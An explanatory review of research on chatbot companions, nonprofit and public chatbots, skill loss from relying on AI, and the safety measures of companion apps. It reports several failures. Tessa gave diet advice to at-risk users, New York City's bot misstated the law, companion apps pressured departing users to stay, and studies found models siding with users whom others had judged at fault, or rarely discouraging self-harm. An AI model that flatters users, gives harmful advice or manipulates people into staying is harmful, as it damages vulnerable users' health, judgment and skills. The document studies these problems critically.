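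Writing a character card, by contrast, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In another test, Zhao and colleagues added a character profile and explicitly unsafe instructions to Llama's system prompt, and refusals fell from 91.4% to 63.3%. They give no refusal rate for the profile alone in that comparison, so we can't tell from it how an ordinary card like Amanda's would affect refusals. The experiments also measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but a model could refuse them all and still flatter its user or encourage dependence.

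### The missing trial

No controlled study appears to have followed people who host their own companions. The closest study is *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which followed 102 adults in Australia who had used role-play companions before. The researchers built their own site, with characters modeled on 500 popular ones from Character.AI, and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants chatted for a week and then stopped for a week.

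People who started with few signs of depression, loneliness or social anxiety stayed fairly stable. The more vulnerable groups felt better for a while when they chatted, but their moods fluctuated more, and some had worse symptoms of depression after the week without the companion. The researchers were not selling a product, so this pattern can occur even when the deployer does not profit from use.

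The study is weak evidence that the companions caused the decline, because every participant used one and symptoms of depression can rise and fall over two weeks anyway. Losing access might also have hurt people more than the chats did. If so, home users who never lose access would avoid that harm, but they might never stop using the companion. Deng and colleagues also excluded people with serious mental illness, and their participants could not choose the model as a home user can.

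Without a controlled study, nobody can tell whether hosting a companion makes people more attached to it or whether people who are already attached are more likely to host one. It is also unknown whether swiping for new replies and editing them increases flattery in practice, and whether writing a character makes people more detached from it or more absorbed in it.

A trial could answer part of this fairly cheaply, because SillyTavern is open source and researchers could alter it. They could recruit people who already host companions and, for a month, disable swiping and editing for a random half of them. If the people who kept these features ended up with more flattering companions and missed them more, users' own choices would be causing some of the effects that critics attribute to companies. To measure persistent harm, the trial would also need a group that gave up its companions for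 the month, and the most attached users would be the least likely to agree.

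## Do nonprofit and public chatbots avoid these harms?

Nobody has run that trial on home users, but researchers have tested chatbots that charities and universities offer, sometimes comparing their users with people who had no chatbot. These services give users no more control than a company's app does, but they aren't run for profit.

### A charity's chatbot that gave diet advice

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, funded the work. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Fitzsimmons-Craft explained that Tessa could send only answers people had written in advance because the team had judged that AI wasn't ready for people at risk of an eating disorder.

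This version did some good. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or to a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen by 0.19 standard deviations more in the chatbot group, enough to move a typical woman from the 50th percentile for concern to about the 42nd. Depression and anxiety improved no more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group.

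The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high with the chatbot as on the waiting list. If 80% of the women on the waiting list had stayed free of one (an invented figure), their odds would be 4 to 1. The odds with the chatbot would then be 8.5 to 1, or about 89%. The trial's margin of error would put the true figure between 83% and 93%.

Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, ran Tessa for NEDA for free. In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, so Tessa could compose answers that nobody had written or checked. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon advised her to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

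NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots. Gizmodo reports that a psychologist who tried the chatbot before it was taken down got similar advice, and that about 2,500 people had used it. Outsiders cannot tell how many of them received diet tips.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the new feature. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. If Thompson is right, NEDA was in much the same position as someone whose companion app changes overnight, because Cass changed the chatbot that NEDA had paid for and offered under its own name. Researchers had tested the earlier version, so the trial's results no longer applied to the chatbot that people were using.

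Maxwell observed that the advice might sound harmless to most people. It resembles what an ordinary diet program recommends, and a model trained on general health writing could easily produce it for someone it would hurt. Tessa's failure therefore points to the model and to a deployer that didn't check it. The user's choices and the length of the conversation mattered little, since a plain question and a request for more detail were enough to produce the advice.

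Prewritten answers can also go wrong. In October 2022 the director of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips. Rauws said this text came from the script, not generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Either way, NEDA had a warning seven months before Maxwell's screenshots. Some groups still prefer scripts. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that holds conversations about body image using fixed rules.

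NEDA was also closing its telephone helpline after more than 20 years. In March 2023 Thompson told its volunteers that the charity would "pivot" to AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. Thompson later said that closing the helpline and using Tessa were separate decisions, and that NEDA had never meant to suggest that Tessa could replace human contact. The trial showed that the scripted chatbot was better than waiting, but it provided little evidence about whether the chatbot was better than a trained volunteer, which was the relevant comparison for anyone who would have called the helpline.

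### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, running on Microsoft's AI service, to help business owners understand the city's rules. When the news organizations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024, it misstated local policies and told businesses they could do things the law forbids. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city was keeping it online anyway.

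The city responded mostly by adding warnings. According to THE CITY (2024), the page began to describe the chatbot as a "beta product" and told visitors not to treat its answers as legal advice, although the bot was meant to give businesses trusted information about the law. The city also corrected some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would take (The Markup, 2026). It had taken the chatbot down by February 4, 2026, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, almost two years after the bot's errors became public.

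Engagement optimization does not explain the errors in New York City's chatbot, because wrong legal advice would not keep anyone chatting longer. The errors came from a model that answered fluently without reliable knowledge of city law, and they lasted because of how the city managed the project. Mayor Eric Adams had promised "the best chatbot system on the globe", which may have made withdrawing it embarrassing. Building the bot's foundations cost nearly $600,000, StateScoop reports. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a wider overhaul of digital services that had cost $100 million by the time of the New York City Comptroller's audit. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found poor project management and poor oversight of contractors.

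An elected government answers to voters and auditors, but in this case they took longer to act than the users who embarrassed NEDA in a day. A company might have withdrawn the bot sooner for fear of lawsuits, or might have kept it for the same reasons the city did.

### A therapy chatbot with staff watching

The favorable evidence comes mainly from Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson have been developing at Dartmouth College since 2019. Therabot composes its own replies, whereas the chatbot that Jacobson studied with Fitzsimmons-Craft took the more cautious approach of following a script (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*).

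*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the first trial, which recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and some had more than one of these. The team randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

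The table shows how much more the Therabot group improved than the waiting-list group. The figures come from *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, National Elf Service's independent appraisal of the trial. The last two rows are in standard deviations, with 95% margins of error. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 or more large.

| Extra improvement with Therabot | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
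|---|---|---|
| Depression (points on a 27-point scale) | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Anxiety | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight concerns | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the group given Therabot. After eight weeks, that group's depression scores had fallen by 7.93 points, while scores in the waiting-list group had fallen by 4.22. So a little under half of the Therabot group's improvement can be credited to having Therabot.

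Even that share may be somewhat too high. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and people still waiting for help may rate their condition as worse. The volunteers were probably more open to AI than most patients, and about a quarter of participants were receiving other treatment. Still, the trial made the comparison required by the test for persistent harm, and people with Therabot were better off on average.

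Therabot's users also had a safeguard that no home user has, because staff read every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted the participant when something was wrong. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent 260 messages on average, or about 27,600 in total, so if each message got one reply, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,100.

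That is a low error rate, but at the same rate, a million users would mean about 120,000 corrections over the same period (13 ÷ 106 × 1,000,000). The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with people paid to watch it. Such supervision is rare even in research. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026), Therabot had the most rigorous human oversight of the chatbots reviewed, and most of the studies reported no human monitoring.

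Some participants grew attached to Therabot. They reported a bond about as strong as the one patients report with human therapists, often started conversations themselves, and sometimes wrote in the middle of the night. Jacobson had not expected people to treat the software almost like a friend. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that some participants seemed disappointed when the trial ended.

Heinz said the team was "never optimizing toward engagement for the sake of engagement", and gave Therabot a cartoonish face to remind users they were talking to a machine. But Heinz also acknowledged that the models underneath such chatbots can be sycophantic and "engaging for the sake of engagement". Attachment to Therabot therefore seems to come from the model, the conversation and perhaps the patients' need for someone to talk to, as the British trial also suggested.

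A bond may be part of what makes therapy work, so it is not necessarily a harm. Dominic Candido, a psychologist who was not involved in the project, worries more about constant access. He is available to his own patients only in emergencies because he thinks being able to ask a question at any hour can create dependence. Therabot's developers consider that access an advantage. The trial's four weeks of treatment and four weeks of follow-up were too short to show whether it creates dependence.

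### A tutor that few students talked to

In 2023, Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, launched Khanmigo, an AI tutor that relies on OpenAI's technology. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and offers hints until students find the answer themselves.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy's chatbot, Khanmigo, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in math were already scheduled for daily small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, where students could open Khanmigo with one click. The other grades continued with their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other math software.

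The program raised math scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year and by 0.08 in the second year. These gains resemble what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. Each hour of practice added about 0.0072 standard deviations. An earlier study of the platform without Khanmigo estimated 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Students got the exercises and Khanmigo together, so the trial cannot isolate the tutor's effect, but the exercises alone could explain the gains.

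One likely reason is that students rarely talked to Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low matched students' messages with their exercises in the second year and found that 96% had tried it. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies like "idk". One student wanted just the answer because the exercise already counted as wrong and redoing it seemed pointless.

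Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, had reached a similar conclusion before the trial appeared. He said in an interview that the tutor was "a non-event" for many students (reprinted in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*).

### Is low use the price of restraint?

Khanmigo probably got less use because it didn't simply give students the answers. A tutor that did would have pleased students who wanted only answers, and a company rewarded for every message would have had a reason to build one. But this doesn't show that a chatbot has to be a little manipulative for anyone to use it.

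The rest of the evidence fits this explanation less well. In January 2026 Khan Academy changed the tutor to open by default soon after the page loaded, a classic way to increase use, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. The effort of explaining their own confusion seems to have held students back. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring program in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but used it for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

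Therabot's developers say it wasn't optimized for engagement either, yet people used it for more than six hours on average, spread over about 24 days, or roughly 15 minutes on each day of use. Therabot's users had volunteered and wanted relief from their symptoms, and the app prompted them daily at first. The Tennessee students were 11- to 14-year-olds whose schools had assigned them extra math. How much people use a chatbot may depend more on whether they want what it offers than on whether its deployer tries to keep them using it.

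A student who ignores a tutor is unlikely to depend on it but also gets no benefit from it, so nonprofits have good reasons to want people to use their chatbots more. Heinz lists the chance of keeping patients engaged as one of Therabot's strengths. Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo to prompt students to explain their thinking, and Khan describes using data to find which changes engage students more in learning in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*. The same post advertises "playful rewards", which are similar to the unlockable rewards on Virginia's list of risky designs.

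The method is therefore similar to Meta's in that the deployer changes the chatbot and sees how users respond, but it defines success differently. In Tennessee, students who chatted more with Khanmigo had slightly higher scores, but the link disappeared once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for how many skills each student had mastered. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that Khan Academy would gain little by increasing the number of chats for its own sake. If students learned as much with fewer messages, a deployer that cares about learning should be content, while one that sells advertisements would lose money.

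### Commercial suppliers and nonprofit ambitions

All four of these chatbots used, or may have used, commercial technology, and all four deployers had something to gain from people using them. The last column of the table lists plausible motives, but it doesn't prove that anyone acted on them.

| Chatbot | Deployer | Technology | What the deployer could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | NEDA, a charity | Cass, a company | Support that costs less than a staffed helpline |
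| Business chatbot | New York City | Microsoft | Credit for modernizing services |
| Therabot | Dartmouth researchers | A language model that they trained or adapted | Research funding and a future product |
| Khanmigo | Khan Academy, a nonprofit | OpenAI | Wider reach and license fees from schools |

It is unclear whether Therabot's team built it on an existing model. Heinz told Valley News that the team had trained its own model from scratch and ran it on servers that the university controls. But the trial paper, as quoted in National Elf Service's appraisal, describes a large language model "fine-tuned on expert-curated mental health dialogues", and fine-tuning normally starts with a model that someone, often a company, has already trained. Even a nonprofit's own model can be as sycophantic as a company's, as the Allen Institute's models were.

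Neither diet tips nor false legal advice would obviously keep people talking to a chatbot. The two chatbots that gave this advice both ran on a company's technology, so their failures could still be called commercial. Cass may have upgraded Tessa because maintaining one system for all its customers was cheaper, although its statements don't establish this. But that would be a motive to save money, which charities and cities share, rather than a motive to keep people talking.

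Nonprofits that deploy chatbots can also emphasize the results that favor them. Khan stresses that Khan Academy did not design or run the Tennessee trial. But in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan calls a gain of 0.14 standard deviations "the number I want to anchor on". That is about twice the program's average effect, and it is the estimate for a full year of participation in the second year, when results were better. Oreopoulos and Low explain that such estimates are too high if students keep some benefit after leaving the remedial sessions.

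Therabot may not remain a university project. As of August 2026 it was available only in research studies, but Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it to the public, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). If the company sells subscriptions, its owners will have to decide how much to spend on staff who read the replies. Researchers would learn more about the profit motive by comparing Therabot before and after that change than by comparing different chatbots.

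### Pressure to stay

Two cases show that chatbots can make errors and give bad advice even when their deployers aren't seeking profit. Pressure on users to stay may depend more on profit. No account of these four chatbots describes one pleading with users who tried to leave, as the companion apps did, and Therabot's team plans a formal hand-off at the end of each study.

The evidence for the second half of the distinction is much weaker. Nobody seems to have sent these four chatbots hundreds of goodbyes and counted the manipulative replies. The closest evidence is Flourish's clean record, but Flourish is not a nonprofit. The four chatbots also offered diet, legal, therapeutic and mathematical help, while the apps that manipulated departing users offered companionship. A commercial tax chatbot probably wouldn't manipulate departing users either.

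Two of the four chatbots gave harmful or unlawful advice, but this count doesn't show whether nonprofits do better overall. Even if the four were a random sample, the true share among all nonprofit and public chatbots could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The sample isn't random, because Tessa and the New York chatbot became famous for failing, while Therabot and Khanmigo are prominent partly because researchers tested them in large or unusual trials.

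More cases would help answer the question about errors, but the question about pressure is easier to test. Researchers could send 200 scripted goodbyes to each of a dozen nonprofit chatbots, including some built for companionship, and to commercial chatbots with the same purposes. If the nonprofit chatbots also pressured users to stay, the pressure would probably come from the models or the characters.

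## Does relying on AI weaken skill and judgment whoever owns it?

Relying on a chatbot can weaken people's skills and judgment even when its answers are right, nothing pressures them to keep using it, and no company gains from their reliance. People learn most skills by attempting a task, making mistakes and working out what went wrong. If an AI does the task, they get the result without the practice. If its answer reads well, they may also accept it without checking, and so miss its errors and the chance to learn from them.

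Good work produced with AI can hide this loss, so researchers have to take the AI away and test what people can do alone.

### Answers or hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In fall 2023, about fifty math classes worked on practice problems in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which the researchers designed with teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The students then took a test without AI.

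The table sets the scores of the group without AI at 100. The figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

| Group | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

Students with GPT Base did much better in practice but 17% worse on the test than students who practiced without AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm, but its users learned no more than the control group despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. Judged by practice results alone, both chatbots would have seemed very successful.

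### Programmers who skipped the errors

Working adults can lose practice in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

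The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). People without AI had run into more errors while they worked, and Shen and Tamkin think resolving those errors taught them the library. Screen recordings showed that participants used the assistant in six ways, with very different results.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
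| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly higher than the average for people who had no AI. These groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions.

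Balepur, Baumler and colleagues avoided part of that problem in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) by randomly assigning 54 computer science students one of two AI tools to help them build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used Aider, an open-source agent that edits the user's code directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

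Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but they understood their own code much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When they later had to add features without the agent, they did slightly better than the other students because they started from better code. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for the quality of that first version, the agent users did worse than the others. Agent users who pasted the task into the prompt and accepted every edit automatically understood their code least.

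### Less patience, and cheaper help

People who rely on AI may also become less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) describes randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their work at first, but they then performed worse without it and gave up more often. Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and her co-authors suggest that using AI leads people to expect immediate answers. Using a model on a home computer would have the same effect.

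*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could request simulated AI help. People asked more often when help cost less, which matters for home users because they pay almost nothing per question once the model is running. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, but weaker puzzle solvers may have asked more often in the first place, so this result is less reliable evidence of the help's effect.

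Skill loss is harder to measure outside experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite competitions. This is only a correlation, and elite programmers may use AI differently. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale, while data from everyday use cover millions of people but don't record what they can do alone. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

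### A university's own assistant

The University of Maryland built an AI assistant for its courses and wanted to test it before offering it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). This case is useful for asking whether ownership matters, because a public university has no obvious reason to keep students chatting.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues published the results in October 2026 as *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. The trial involved 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates. The team randomly chose half the instructors to add the assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and used materials the instructors selected. Where both groups taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the sections with the assistant, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about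 the 36th. Across all courses, the gap was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Students with access also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

These figures look like strong evidence that AI damages learning. But as Bartanen (2026) observes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those used it in a single session. If the whole effect came from these users, the loss for each of them would have to be:

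**Effect per user = average effect ÷ share who used it = 0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations**

A loss that large would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 3rd, which is hard to believe when so many students opened the assistant only once. Some of the effect must have had another cause or been due to chance. An official assistant might have encouraged students to use ChatGPT more freely. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could also have shifted the average.

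The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a student relies on AI, but more about what students want from it. Of their requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% involved practice and test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

### Advice after a quarrel

Judgment about other people also depends on practice, including the uncomfortable experience of hearing from a friend that you were wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI takes the user's side instead.

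They first checked how often models do this by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they chose, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

Seven of the models were open-weight. According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues ran two of these, small models from Meta and Mistral, on a machine with a single graphics processor. This kind of flattery comes largely from training, so running a model locally gives no general protection from it.

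Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that the forum had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how approval changed their answers compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

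| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologizing, improving the situation or changing one's behavior. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. People also trusted the approving AI more, rated its replies higher and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

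The live chatbot was GPT-4o with an instruction from the researchers. One version of the instruction told it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other told it to treat them as the opposite. Someone who hosts a companion can easily write something close to the first version, such as a character card that asks for unconditional support, perhaps without meaning to distort anything.

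The experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from flattery, because they had no neutral chatbot. An AI that calls your behavior immoral probably makes you doubt yourself, which would also widen the gap. Cheng and colleagues explain that they didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also had no group that went without advice, which the test for persistent harm would require. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

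People trusted a reply less when it was labeled as AI, but it changed their judgments just as much. A friendlier tone made no difference to their judgments either, so a home user who makes a flattering character sound more neutral would probably gain little. People who saw the adviser as objective were more strongly affected. Someone who wrote the character herself might therefore be influenced less, since she has less reason to think its opinion is impartial.

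*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a related harm and includes a neutral chatbot, which presents several perspectives without taking a side. If agreeable AI makes ordinary conversation seem like hard work, people may also practice it less.

### Confidence without better judgment

Flattery can distort opinions as well as behavior. Rathje and colleagues (2025), cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), report that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases overconfidence.

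An AI could have this effect without praising anyone. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. Some got feedback that tended to confirm their current guess, some got feedback that could disprove it, and some used GPT with no special instructions. The researchers predicted that people using ordinary GPT would gain more confidence than those whose feedback could disprove their guess, but that fewer of them would find the rule. As in the model of delusional spirals, the reasoning is that a wrong guess seems better supported when every new example fits it, even though nobody has tested the guess.

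### Whose systems were these?

None of the main experiments tested a company's chatbot exactly as the company sells it.

| Experiment | Model | Who set up the system |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | The researchers |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | The researchers, with Anthropic's support |
| Balepur and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | The researchers, partly with open-source software |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | A public university |
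| Cheng and colleagues (live chat) | GPT-4o | The researchers |

A deployer's wish to keep people talking therefore cannot explain these results. The developer's training may still have affected them, because OpenAI trained every model in the table. A differently trained model might flatter less when giving advice, but training matters less for skill, because any model that can write the answer can take away the user's practice in working it out. The best open-weight models of 2026 should be much more capable than the GPT-4 that the Turkish students used.

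The models that fit on an ordinary home computer are weaker, and their mistakes could affect people in two ways. A user who trusts a weak model as much as a strong one will accept more errors. A user who notices the errors may start checking, which reduces the damage and provides practice too. Suppose that a check always reveals a mistake:

**Share of wrong answers accepted = share of wrong answers × (1 − share of answers checked)**

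In an invented example, a strong model is wrong 5% of the time and its user checks 20% of its answers, so she accepts a wrong answer 4% of the time. If she switches to a model she runs at home that is wrong 15% of the time, she has to check 73% of its answers instead of 20% to do as well.

People also learn from errors only if they resolve them themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, those who repeatedly had the AI fix their errors were the slowest group and had the lowest scores. A weak home model could easily lead someone to keep asking for corrections in this way.

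Direct evidence on whether people rely less on weaker models is scarce. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 is much better at reasoning than GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that the course tasks rarely needed the stronger model. The analysis measured learning, not how often people accepted wrong answers. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people a strong or a weak model under the same name and counting the wrong answers they accept.

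One advantage of user control is that a downloaded model stays available, whereas the loss in Turkey appeared after students no longer had the chatbot. If people never have to work without AI, losing the skill may matter less, much as few people now suffer from being slow at long division. But this argument works best for tasks that the AI performs reliably, because people need some of the skill themselves to notice when it fails, and home users have more failures to notice.

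### Would people choose the tutor?

The usual reply to these findings is that the AI's design matters more than its presence, and good evidence supports this. Besides GPT Tutor, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools built by instructors for their courses raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. The margin of error is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, but excludes zero. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also found a benefit among 334 university students.

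A home user can copy some of these designs. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for students preparing for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The researchers gave each model only two prompts, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for tutoring, along with the student's mistakes from an earlier test.

But telling a chatbot to act as a tutor isn't enough. GPT Base was also instructed to act as a math tutor, and students still learned less with it. GPT Tutor used input from teachers, which someone studying alone usually doesn't have.

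The bigger problem is that people often prefer the version that harms their learning. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students said they understood less with the coding agent but still preferred it because it was quick and easy. At Maryland, instructors could switch the assistant from answering directly to guiding students toward the answer, but only two had it in guiding mode at the end of the term. In Oreopoulos and Low's trial, students also made little use of Khan Academy's tutor, which withholds answers.

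Forbidding AI doesn't always work either. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These were paid workers who may have wanted to finish quickly, not people who had decided to learn something for themselves.

Some people do choose the harder way of using an assistant. In the main trial, Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible, but of the 25 people whose use of the assistant they recorded, 21 asked it for at least one explanation and seven asked only about concepts. A home user with the same motivation can set up a tutor that gives only hints. But she can also remove that safeguard as soon as a problem gets hard, which the Turkish students using GPT Tutor could not do.

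## What do people gain and lose when no company supervises the chat?

Nobody enforces a strict tutor on a home computer, and other safeguards go unenforced too. Someone who drops a deployer to escape its motives also loses any staff and filters it uses to protect people.

How much a user loses without company supervision depends on what the company was doing. In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required four companion services to describe how they had protected children from July to September that year. Their answers, summarized in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, differ widely. The regulator did not test whether they were true.

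Character.AI had 37 people working on safety. It filtered users' messages and the models' replies, and it directed users to help when a message matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. Users under 18 got a notice after an hour of chatting. Chai had 6.5 safety staff. Nomi had seven employees, none dedicated to safety. Chub AI also had no safety staff, and it did not check its models' replies or look for signs of self-harm in users' messages. None of the four had a robust age check, since they relied on app store ratings or on what users said about their age.

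Someone who switches to a model they run at home therefore loses a good deal of protection if they were using Character.AI, but very little if they were using Chub AI.

### Which protections come with the file

Some protections are part of the model, so a user downloads them with it. Others exist only in the service around it.

| Protection | Where it operates | What a home user has |
|---|---|---|
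| Refusing dangerous requests, suggesting help in a crisis | Mostly the model's training | Whatever the developer trained in |
| Filters that check messages and replies | The service | Nothing, unless she installs one |
| Age checks | The service or the app store | Nothing |
| Time reminders and usage limits | The service or the phone | Whatever she sets up |
| Staff who read reports of failures | The service | Nobody |
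| Corrections after a failure | The service and the developer | A newer version, if she learns of it and downloads it |
| Someone to hold liable | The deployer, perhaps the developer | Perhaps the developer |

Either a separate system or the chat model itself can detect a crisis. Chai described a separate system that spots messages about self-harm and passes them to a different model, which replies with resources. But eSafety found that Chai did not direct such users to help, perhaps because Chai was still introducing the system. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model learns to notice distress and responds better than a separate detector would. If Nomi is right, people who run a model at home keep this protection. But in the tests on real delusional conversations, the small model Qwen3.5-9B hardly ever discouraged users from harming themselves or others.

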